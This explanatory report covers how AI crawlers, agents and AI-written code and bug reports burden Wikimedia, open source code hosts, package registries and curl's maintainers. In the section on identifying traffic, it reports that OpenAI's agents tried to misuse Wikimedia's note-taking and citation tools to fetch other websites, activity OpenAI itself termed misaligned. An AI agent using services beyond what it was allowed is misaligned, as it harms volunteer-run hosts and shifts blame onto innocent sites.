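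The page requests were almost certainly not the problem. Even 10 million of them would be 0.04 percent of Wikimedia's monthly page views. Several hundred thousand database queries could matter much more, depending on how heavy they were and how close together they arrived.

The query service was also in poor shape before the agents came. It runs on Blazegraph, database software that its developers abandoned in 2018, and an earlier corruption took about 60 days to repair. In January 2026, scrapers took the service down completely, and the emergency block also stopped a user whose program made two requests an hour. The foundation plans to replace the software by the end of the plan year. A sturdier service might have survived May's traffic, but a charity that spends money on withstanding scrapers has less for its other work.

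### Fewer human readers

While bots have added to the load, fewer people are reaching Wikipedia through search engines. The Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90 percent of visitors have historically arrived through Google, and that this flow is now in "structural decline". One target in Datta's guide is to keep the fall in page views from Google under 10 percent by the end of December.

Losing these readers frees up very little capacity, because people mostly read popular pages that the cache can serve with little computing work. The readers matter as a source of volunteers and money. The foundation estimates that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit, or one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500. The reader estimate counts devices, so someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice.

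Any count of human readers also depends on how well Wikimedia recognises bots. An analysis in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, puts readership at 177 billion after removing known bots. The analysis warns that filters always miss a significant share of bots, and that the real human audience is probably smaller than the charts show.

When Wikimedia improves its filter, it reclassifies some human views as bot views, so readership appears to fall even if nobody has left. Suppose a filter counts 100 views as human in one year, but 5 come from disguised bots. The next year, people make 85 views and disguised bots make 15. The filter still counts 100 human views, although the real number has fallen from 95 to 85, or about 10 percent. If engineers then correct only the second year, the chart shows a drop of 15 percent. Two years can be compared reliably only if the same filter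 is applied to both, and even then bots may have become better at avoiding it.

A falling count also can't show why people stayed away. One possible cause is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) isolates their effect on Wikipedia. A summary may satisfy readers before they click, but it often cites Wikipedia and could send some of them there.

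The study uses difference-in-differences, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for Stack Overflow, but its comparison group is unusually similar. It matches each English article with the German or French article on the same subject and tracks monthly search traffic to both. This works because Google introduced the summaries in different places at different times.

Matching articles this way rules out many other explanations, because a school exam or a discovery about photosynthesis should affect both versions roughly equally. The method still assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without the summaries. That assumption fails if, for example, English speakers were taking up chatbots faster than German speakers.

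The study finds a substantial fall in English search traffic relative to the other languages. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that puts the loss of search referrals at about 5 percent, and reports that Google disputes referrals as a measure. Whether or not they are a good way to judge Google, referrals are the right measure for Wikipedia's future supply of volunteers, because only people who reach the site can see an edit button or a donation request.

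By industry estimates, 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's traffic comes from unpaid search results, somewhat less than the foundation's own figure. A 5 percent loss of search visits would therefore be a loss of about 4 percent of all visits. If donors and editors fell in proportion, Wikipedia would eventually have about 300,000 fewer donors and 11,000 fewer editors. This is probably too pessimistic, because someone who only wants a date and finds it in a summary was unlikely to become an editor. On the other hand, a comparison between languages largely misses the effect of ChatGPT, because people can also use it in German and French, and any equal loss of visits across the languages cancels out.

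So far, these losses are far smaller than the 99 percent fall in new questions on Stack Overflow. Wikipedia's editors can also improve an article without waiting for a reader's question. Evidence that AI has reduced the number of editors is much weaker than evidence that it has reduced visits. The foundation says that the most active volunteers, such as administrators, are not being replaced fast enough, but it adds that the community has "long observed" this, so AI can't be the only cause.

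The effect of AI summaries also varies by site. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, other research found that the same Google feature increased engagement on Reddit, perhaps because of Reddit's particular place in the summaries. A person who wants other people's opinions may click through to the discussion, whereas a summary of an encyclopedia article often contains everything the reader wanted.

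### Code hosts, maps and package registries

Many other free services have less capacity than Wikipedia and far more pages that nobody normally reads. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open source projects are struggling with aggressive crawlers, and includes an account from Drew DeVault, founder of the code host SourceHut.

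Code hosts are especially exposed to crawlers because they create pages on request. A project with 500 files and 10,000 saved changes has up to 5 million possible pages showing one file after one change, and nearly 50 million comparing two saved versions. Developers open a few hundred of these in a week. A crawler that follows every link makes the server build many pages that no person has ever requested. Library catalogues have a similar weakness if every combination of search filters has its own web address.

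Wikimedia has this problem too, because it hosts the tools volunteers use to write its software. Mueller and colleagues found scrapers on its bug tracker and code review platform, where they take up resources meant for contributors.

OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and correct, delivers its map as small square images called tiles. Four tiles cover the whole world at zoom level 1, and each level after that has four times as many as the one before. Level 18 therefore has almost 69 billion, far too many for a small organisation to draw in advance. A crawler requesting tiles at the most detailed levels could keep the server drawing new ones almost indefinitely.

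In February 2026, however, OpenStreetMap's maintainers discussed a flood of requests for those first four tiles, which are the easiest to cache. A participant had listed the pages that the requests named as their source. Firefishy (2026), in *Flooding tile server to 1/[0-1]/[0-1] to all featured raster map services*, judged that three of the four names were "likely AI scrapers", because a large group of scrapers on home internet connections had used the same names before. This is an informed guess, because any program can fake these names. The scrapers may have been opening OpenStreetMap's web pages in a full browser, which loads the world map automatically.

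Unlike crawled websites, package registries get repeated requests for the same files, because agents tend to install popular packages. Caches handle this well, and the main cost is bandwidth. At 10 megabytes a copy, the 2 billion yearly downloads of the scikit-learn library alone would total about 20 petabytes, an average of roughly 5 gigabits per second. Build systems already generated a lot of this kind of traffic before coding agents existed.

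Agents add to this traffic when they start each task in a fresh workspace, without the copies of packages that an installer normally keeps for reuse. At 2 megabytes a package, an agent that installs the same 50 packages ten times in a day downloads a gigabyte for one developer. The agent's operator could easily avoid much of this downloading by keeping one shared copy of each package, without making the agent any less useful.

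### Telling one kind of traffic from another

The three main kinds of AI traffic place different loads on a host, and they leave different traces in its logs:

| Kind of traffic | Typical requests | Main burden on the host | Clue in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawl | Every page or file, including rare ones | Work at the central servers; bandwidth for media | Steady reading of unrelated pages |
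| Looking something up for a user | A few pages relevant to one question | Usually light for each question, heavier if it involves database queries | Short bursts on one subject |
| An agent installing packages | The same popular files, repeatedly | Bandwidth | The name of the installer program |

The 3.4 ratio is an average over all bots, so it does not hold for every AI request. A chatbot that looks up the new pope for a million users reads a page that is already in the cache, and may put no more load on the servers than a million human readers would. The load from an agent doing research is harder to predict, since it may open 30 pages, some of them obscure, where a person would have opened two.

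The clues often fail to show who made a request or why. Registry operators can rarely tell from their logs whether an agent, a person or a build system installed a package, because all three use the same installers. Hosts also cannot see how a page is used after it is requested. A search engine's crawler reads a site much as a training crawler does, and one company may use the pages for both purposes.

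Programs can identify themselves by sending a label called a user agent with each request. Some AI companies use one label for their training crawlers and another for pages fetched on behalf of a user. Wikimedia requires automated programs to give a distinctive name and a contact address, but for years it hardly enforced the rule. Accurate labels would mostly show who is using the servers and why, but operators who expect their scrapers to be blocked have a good reason to use false ones. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. Blocking requests under that company's name may therefore penalize it for traffic it didn't send.

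Network addresses used to be a useful second check, because large crawlers ran from data centres whose owners were easy to look up. Wikimedia's *Dr Strangebot*, a talk at its 2026 developer meeting, describes scrapers that instead send requests through residential proxies, which are ordinary home connections that carry somebody else's traffic. The household may not know about it, because the proxy software can be inside a phone app or a cheap smart device. If each connection makes only 15 requests, like a person reading a few pages, a scraper sending 5,000 requests a second goes through 20,000 home addresses a minute.

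Behaviour is a better signal of machine traffic than names or addresses, and Wikimedia used it to arrive at the 65 percent figure. But the test it started from, whether a visitor runs JavaScript, works less well on agents that operate a real browser, because they run the code just as a person's browser does. Such a test can also misclassify the few people who switch JavaScript off.

Identifying the company behind the traffic is harder still. Wikimedia attributed the 2026 activity to OpenAI by combining its own investigation with research by outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisations METR and Transluce. It announced the result five months after the May outage. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, said the effort required was itself a concern. A volunteer who runs a documentation site alone couldn't carry out such an investigation.

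The operator of an agent is in a better position because it can record every request at the source, though Petrillo and Müller's experience with large companies suggests that such records can be incomplete or scattered across teams. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", but Novaknown reports that Wikimedia has not said whether it was one of them.

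Agents can also make an innocent host look responsible for their traffic by sending requests through it. Wikimedia found that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to use its public note-taking tool to fetch pages from other websites, and it believes that some of their edits were meant to misuse a citation tool in the same way. When such a request succeeds, the other website logs it as a visit from Wikimedia.

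## AI-written contributions in project records

AI-written code changes leave a fuller record than a program that only reads a website, which leaves little more than a log entry. The changes stay in the project's public history, often with a line crediting the tool. Researchers have used those lines to estimate how much of open source is AI-written, and pull request records to study what happens to AI-written changes after they are submitted to maintainers.

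### How much of the work is AI-made

Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk examined commits made to fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026 and found declared AI involvement in under 1 percent of those commits. He counted a commit if its author was a known autonomous agent or its message named an AI tool as co-author. A wider scan of the same six months covered the GitHub projects behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries, and the share was 4.13 percent. The monthly share in those projects rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026.

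The two counts differ mainly because they cover different projects. RedMonk chose projects with many contributors and favoured ones written in C, whereas the most depended-on packages include many smaller, newer and company-run projects. The wider scan also recognised more kinds of credit line, but these added only about half a percentage point. AI use is very uneven even among the most depended-on packages, where about four in five active projects had no declared AI commit all year and a hundred projects accounted for 85 percent of the total.

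Most of the growth came from people who commit under their own names and credit an AI tool. Their share rose from 0.08 to 4.92 percent of commits, while agents with their own accounts began and ended the year at about 0.4 percent. Much of the increase came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which adds a credit line by default, so a team that switches to it from a tool that doesn't will look as if it has just started using AI.

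All these figures omit undeclared use, because anyone can delete the credit line and some tools never add one. In the wider scan, over a third of the projects that keep written instructions for coding agents had no declared AI commit during the year. Counts also depend heavily on which traces researchers search for. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for agents' own accounts, credit lines, tags in authors' names and configuration files. They found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154, about one in thirty.

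Some agents also appear mostly in pull requests and others mostly in commits. AIDev, a widely used dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus could identify only 843 Codex commits. Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which erases the credit to the agent. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in the dataset. Studies based on pull requests therefore miss much of the AI-assisted work that developers commit directly.

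In the 315,426 projects with at least one AI-credited commit between December 2025 and April 2026, the share of commits credited to AI rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March. The share for open source as a whole must be lower, because these figures exclude projects with no AI-credited commits. The counts also include false matches, so they are not a strict minimum. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, about a quarter of the credit-line matches in the 2025 data and about a tenth in the 2026 data were wrong.

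### Whose agents they are

Many developers use agents on projects they control, where no volunteer has to review the result. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked who had merged 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users. The users had merged 95 percent of these themselves, and in 90 percent no other account had approved the change.

Half of this sample came from people with no visible tie to the project, yet they too had merged nearly all of their own accepted changes. GitHub lets only people with write access merge, so most of these contributors must have been insiders whose membership was not public. Studies that rely on GitHub's public labels may therefore count some insiders as outsiders.

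The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when developers merge their own work. Hua's main experiment used 19 days in June 2026 when a US export control order cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5. Most Fable 5 users fell back on a model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, which was not statistically significant. The merge rate was already above 90% before Fable 5 was released, so a better model had little room to raise it.

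In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied how long agents' pull requests wait, using 33,596 from the last week of 2024 through July 2025. Of the pull requests that developers or their bots merged, 57.7 percent were merged within six minutes. Merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, so an average waiting time would not describe either group well.

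Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests waited. These differences were larger for agents' pull requests than for people's. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, a typical wait of several hours became 2.8 times as long for agents and 2.2 times as long for people. Russo found that the available measure of the role of the developer who launched the agent explained little of this contrast. Waiting times therefore depend on projects' own habits as well as on insider status.

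The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that in popular Python projects, maintainers merged 90 percent of Codex's pull requests but only 38 percent of those by Devin, another coding agent. Codex works through the account of the developer who launched it, while Devin has its own, so some of the gap may reflect who submitted the change and who had the right to merge it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics predicted merging better than any other group of features, for both people and agents.

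### Pull requests to popular projects

Complaints about AI come mainly from projects that invite strangers to contribute. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies these complaints and then looks for the reported effects in project records. The title compares the problem to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests makes a server unusable.

The researchers collected 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 discussions from a mailing list for open source mentors. They sorted the relevant passages into six themes:

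| Theme | Passages |
|---|---|
| More submissions than people can review | 77 |
| Submissions that look plausible but fall short | 35 |
| Projects closing channels or restricting newcomers | 33 |
| People who submit once and never return | 22 |
| Incentives such as bounties and visible GitHub activity | 19 |
| Exhausted maintainers and mentors | 19 |

One mentor described an AI-written report of a nonsensical problem, followed by an AI-written "fix" that deleted large blocks of code. Other mentors used to teach by looking at a beginner's mistakes to see what the beginner had misunderstood, but AI-written code hides the confusion. The team searched blogs and Reddit for phrases such as "low-quality contributions", so the counts reflect what people complain about rather than how common each problem is.

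To test the complaints, Afroz and colleagues gathered 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues from 294 popular projects between 2023 and 2025. They removed bot accounts, so the data cover people who may or may not have used AI. They used a statistical model to estimate the usual level and weekly variation of each series from 2023 and 2024, then projected it through 2025. The table shows how far the actual figures differed from the projection.

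| | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues submitted | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Issues completed, as a share | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 18.18 percent drop is relative to the projected rate. The merge rate was about 9 percentage points lower, which implies that projects accepted roughly two-fifths of one-time contributors' pull requests instead of the projected half.

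One-time contributors submitted surprisingly few of the extra pull requests, about 25 a week across all 294 projects, or one per project every twelve weeks. Recurring contributors submitted nearly 500 extra a week. They include anyone who submitted more than once to the same project, from a lead maintainer to someone who sent five careless changes in a weekend, so the records can't show how much of the increase was welcome.

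### How far to trust the projection

The study has no unaffected comparison group, unlike the research on Copilot that used R programmers as a control for Python programmers. The break at January 2025 is also a simplification, because people took up AI gradually. Afroz and colleagues chose that year because the complaints converged then. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as the rapid growth in GitHub accounts, counts towards the estimated effect.

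A single project may also account for much of the extra volume. Kibana, a data dashboard made by Elastic, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 equals about a third of the estimated excess for the whole sample. If the increase came from Elastic's own staff, few volunteers had to deal with it.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the break had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which supports the main result, but they did find effects on issues. Issue activity was evidently changing before 2025, so the issue figures in the table deserve little weight.

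The merge rate fell by 3.45 percent for recurring contributors and by much more for one-time contributors, but by only 1.06 percent for everyone together. The mix of the two groups hardly changed, so the combined rate should have fallen by at least 3.45 percent. Separate projections needn't add up, but a discrepancy this large makes the size of the overall fall uncertain.

A lower merge rate can also come from stricter reviewers. Suppose a maintainer used to read every stranger's pull request and merged half of them. If the maintainer now closes the largest fifth unread and treats the rest as before, the rate falls to about 40 percent even though the submissions are no worse. Pull requests from late 2025 also had less time to be accepted before the researchers collected their data. The merge rate for one-time contributors fell by much more than its normal weekly variation, so something probably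 did change for them, but it is unknown how much of the fall was due to poor AI-written code.

### Whether the accepted code holds up

Much of what agents submit is useful. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 completed agent pull requests from before August 2025. Developers merged 72 percent of them, about three-quarters of those without changes. Less experienced members of a project were more likely to merge an agent's work without running the automated checks, so acceptance without changes doesn't always mean that someone checked the work.

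Later defects are a better test of code quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reversed 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. For another agent, OpenHands, the figures were 1.4 percent for the agent and 1.0 percent for people. These comparisons are limited because agents often get different tasks from people, but they give no sign that accepted AI-written code is generally worse.

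In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster or use fewer resources, promised benefits that they could measure. Maintainers had merged 57 percent of the attempts they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61 percent of the rejections.

The researchers then ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved in situations that its tests didn't cover. Among 23 rejected changes that the researchers could run, only six performed as claimed. The two groups were not tested identically, but maintainers seem to have made reasonable choices overall while still letting many mistakes through.

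Reviewers had little evidence for judging the changes, since only 11 percent came with a performance test or benchmark. Acceptance depended heavily on the agent's record in that project, rising from about a third for agents with little record to 70 percent for those with the most. Relying on an agent's record is sensible when checking takes a lot of effort, but it doesn't help a newcomer whose first change is good.

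### Who does the extra reviewing

Comparisons of merged code leave out the work of making it acceptable. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and co-authors of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-generated. Rahman's team also surveyed 239 people with experience reviewing code. Few considered AI authorship alone enough reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who answers questions and takes responsibility after the merge. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing from this list.

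The best evidence on who carries this load predates agents. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies projects owned by Microsoft, whose staff had early access to Copilot. Like the comparison of Python and R packages, it relies on the limited language support of Copilot's code completion at launch, comparing contributors who worked in supported languages with those who worked in others. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests after the launch, and their own commits fell by 19 percent. Less active contributors submitted more code, and pull requests needed 2.4 percent more rework.

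This fits the worry that AI helps occasional contributors write code while the core team checks it. But the Harvard working paper described earlier found that open source developers with AI assistance moved away from reviewing and towards writing code. The two studies cover different developers, and a company's own projects have paid reviewers, which most volunteer projects lack.

AI can also take over part of the review. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), three members of the same group, followed 689 maintainers who began using Copilot's automated reviewer and 1,902 who didn't. The adopters then reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, with 14 percent more comments on each. People submitted more changes in the first month but soon submitted fewer than in the comparison group, while pull requests from bots kept rising.

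Most of those bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a dependency. Agents' accounts opened only 1.7 percent of the pull requests in the study, so the results provide little evidence about a flood of AI-written code. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and those who expected a busy few months had more reason to adopt it. People's pull requests went through slightly faster with the AI reviewer, although those from bots took longer, so reviewing more changes isn't necessarily a loss.

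*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no significant rise in the time projects took to merge pull requests after contributors adopted AI. In its survey, developers worried more about other people's AI-generated code than about their own. They may be overconfident, but they also know which of their own changes they have checked, while a reviewer has to find out.

### Defences and the supply of newcomers

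Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how projects were responding to AI-written contributions and listed 11 measures. They then asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The most popular measures required little effort. Seventy-three percent supported stricter automated tests, and 71 percent would close without review any submission with obvious warning signs, such as a drastic unplanned rewrite. Two-thirds would ask contributors to show that they understood their own changes, and 63 percent would require them to disclose AI use.

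Support was lower for measures that need more labour or new tools. Only 34 percent favoured having more people share the work of sorting submissions, and 39 percent would rely on verified identities or endorsements by trusted members. Respondents were divided on AI reviewers, with 48 percent in favour. One interviewee considered language models "very poor at detecting other LLMs". The survey recorded willingness, so it can't show which measures work.

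Afroz and colleagues argue that the easy defences are a trap. Closing unsolicited changes saves time immediately, but it also turns away rough first attempts by real beginners. Because a beginner may take years to become a maintainer, the project looks healthy long after it has stopped recruiting.

The argument is plausible, but a lower merge rate for one-time contributors doesn't show that it is happening. Most newcomers have always left after a single contribution. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects by Pinto and co-authors in which casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors but produced only 1.73 percent of commits. A project loses little code by turning some of them away. The damage depends on how many of those turned away would have stayed, and rejection discourages people. In another survey that Rahman's team cites, about 30 percent of people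 whose pull requests had failed said the experience put them off.

*Same Project, Different Start* (2026) compared 2,001 people who joined projects through organised events, such as the mentoring programme Google Summer of Code, with 2,001 who joined on their own. Among the event participants, 12.1 percent became core contributors, a significantly higher share than in the other group. In both groups, steady work in the first twelve weeks was associated with longer membership. A project that closes unsolicited changes from strangers but keeps its mentoring may therefore lose few future maintainers. However, on the mentors' mailing list that Afroz and colleagues read, one participant reported that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout.

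AI may also bring in newcomers. In the survey for *From Conversation to Contribution*, 80 percent of respondents agreed that AI support made them more comfortable about contributing for the first time. Researchers won't know whether such people stay until they can follow the newcomers of 2025 and 2026 for several years and compare projects that restricted contributions with similar ones that didn't.

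## What maintainers report: workload and burnout

Most of the evidence on maintainers' workload and burnout comes from what they write about their own work, because a project's public records rarely show how many hours reviewing took or whether anyone was close to quitting. One of the fullest accounts comes from Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who publishes figures on his blog and in a weekly letter. Outsiders can check much of what he writes because the curl team aims to publish every security report once it has dealt with it, including the mistaken ones.

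Curl's main burden is security reports rather than pull requests. Someone who thinks they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, reports it to the team. The team works out whether the flaw exists and whether it is dangerous or an ordinary bug. A confirmed vulnerability gets a severity rating from low to critical and a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that companies consult when deciding what to update. Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, so every new CVE also makes work for security teams around the world.

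### False reports and the end of the bounty

From 2019, curl paid rewards, known as bug bounties, for genuine vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the programme had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities. The share of reports that were genuine fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to about 5 percent in the first half of 2025.

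Stenberg classed about a fifth of the 2025 reports as AI slop. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), show that one such report cited a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Roughly three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor obviously AI-written. Stenberg suspected that AI had produced some of these too, but he also blamed the reward for tempting careless people, whether or not they used AI.

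Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each. Stenberg works on curl full time and had time for this. Some of his teammates had only about three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could take up all of that time.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty, according to an account of one of his talks in LWN, a news site for Linux and free software developers. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. The small fines that Ostrom described don't work on people with disposable accounts either. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee to submit a report, but thought it hostile for a project that wants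 to be open to everyone.

Curl announced the end of its bounty in January 2026 and moved its security reports to GitHub. The number of reports dropped substantially. GitHub's system suited the team badly, partly because it emailed the full text of confidential reports and could not publish invalid ones. Curl therefore returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the bounty.

### Accurate reports at twice the rate

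In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that slop had stopped being a problem in the reports that arrived after the return, and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were again genuine vulnerabilities. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use.

In a weekly letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg put the rate at one report every 20 hours and called the change "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is". *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate in late May at four to five times that of 2024.

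Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement in quality than the end of curl's bounty, which came only weeks earlier. Removing the money probably discouraged some people from sending rubbish, but it can't explain why the number of good reports rose. People from more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, also told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. He calls this an unscientific poll, and developers who recognised the trend were the most likely to answer, but curl's bounty could hardly have affected reports to Firefox.

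A rough calculation shows how the work could increase even as the reports improved. The table uses Stenberg's 2025 estimate of the time each report took, which totals 1.5 to 12 hours across the team.

| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 8.4 |
| Share that were genuine vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Team hours per week | 3–24 | 13–101 |
| Team hours per genuine vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |

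Finding a genuine vulnerability took a third as much of the team's time as before, but the weekly total was four times as high. (Reports had already become more frequent in late 2025, which is why Stenberg's comparison with the whole of that year gives only a doubling.)

The table probably understates the 2026 hours because it assumes that a good report takes no longer than a bad one. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days, and better ones take longer. Searching the code for a function that doesn't exist takes a minute, but assessing a plausible flaw in the handling of an obscure protocol requires someone who knows that protocol. If the flaw is real, the team also has to write a fix, find which version introduced the problem, draft a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter.

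AI helps with some of these steps. Reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. But they are also repetitive and hundreds of lines long, as Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* (2026). He also notes in his letter of 11 April 2026 that very few reporters contribute a fix.

The reports also varied in accuracy. Stenberg later said that an average of 43 percent of reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug. If 15 percent described vulnerabilities, about two in five described neither. Some of those must date from the last weeks of slop in January, and others were duplicates or described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. AI tools had largely stopped inventing crashes, but they were still poor at judging whether odd behaviour was dangerous.

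### Working hours and a month's pause

In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he had typically worked 50 hours a week on curl but was now working more than ever, and spending almost every day on security reports. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. He said the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software it had helped put into so many devices.

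Open source licences generally offer no guarantees, so no law obliges curl's security team to fix a flaw. Some of the maintainers sell support for curl, which commits them to providing secure releases to their customers. But Stenberg (2026) explains in *The 2026 curl team* that membership of the security team is unpaid.

In July 2026, the team accepted no vulnerability reports and called the month a "summer of bliss". The form on HackerOne closed on 1 July and reopened on 3 August. GitHub stayed open for ordinary bugs and pull requests, and paying customers still got full support.

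Stenberg reported afterwards that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, improved the documentation and returned to parts of the code they had neglected. Several kept doing other curl work through the month and enjoyed it, which suggests that security reports were causing much of the strain. The relief doesn't prove that the reports were the whole problem, since some maintainers travelled and most people feel better on holiday.

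Companies could have kept their access to the security team during the July pause by buying a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. A short pause by an overworked team seems to put little pressure on companies to pay for more maintainers.

Only a few reports came in during late August, rather than a wave of saved-up ones. By 13 September, when Stenberg wrote another of his letters, the team had cleared its inbox and confirmed 13 vulnerabilities, and a new batch of reports was arriving. The pause gave people a rest but did not reduce the flow for long. It also carried some risk. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and that report would have waited up to a month if it had come in early July.

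### The October decision to work in public

In his letter of 16 October 2026, Stenberg reported that curl's October release fixed 24 published vulnerabilities. The team had brought the release forward by two weeks because of a serious flaw. Within days, about ten reports were arriving a day, and in his letter of 24 October he described a week spent mostly on sorting, fixing and dismissing them.

From 26 October, the curl team therefore asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, but continued to handle high and critical ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as strained and overloaded and called the change part of a survival strategy.

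Stenberg acknowledged that publishing a report doesn't make it quicker to assess. He hoped more people would share the work by commenting on reports, proposing fixes or checking that a fix covered similar mistakes elsewhere. Well over 90 percent of past submissions had been below high severity, so the change could affect nearly all of the workload. But attackers can read about a minor flaw weeks before users get the release that fixes it. Stenberg accepts that this is unfortunate and limits the practice to flaws whose consequences are not terrible.

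The team had considered dismissing low-severity flaws, but under the CVE system's rules a reporter can appeal, and another organisation may then issue a CVE number anyway. The team instead decided to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. It refuses more of the reports in which an AI tool has found a faulty combination of settings that nobody is likely to use.

Pull requests were increasing too, and many came with long AI-written explanations. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

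The public reports also helped recruitment. Volunteers looking for something to work on could now find it among the open issues, and some returned with fixes. In his letter of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, beating its previous record, and that five newcomers had already reached ten commits. In his letter of 5 December 2026, he credited much of the increase to AI giving people help and confidence.

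Curl's defence brought people in, whereas Afroz and colleagues warned that overloaded projects could protect themselves by shutting out beginners. It also means that Stenberg spends more time reviewing, and nobody knows yet how many of the newcomers will still be there in two years. A well-known project whose leader writes about it every week also attracts helpers more easily than a date library with one maintainer.

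Daniel Gustafsson stepped down from curl's security team in October, leaving six members. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg's letter gives no reason for either decision, so it doesn't show that AI caused them.

### Forty-five findings from one scan

The serious flaw from September was a good argument for letting AI search the code, because Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner, its service for scanning important open source projects. Under a long list of unusual conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The team judged a successful attack extremely difficult and a crash much more likely. In late October, curl signed up for regular scans.

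On 5 November the project received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these recommended replacing correct code with a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem. The scan was very accurate at finding bugs but wrong about vulnerabilities eight times out of nine. Curl had just raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the team might have confirmed a few more vulnerabilities a year earlier.

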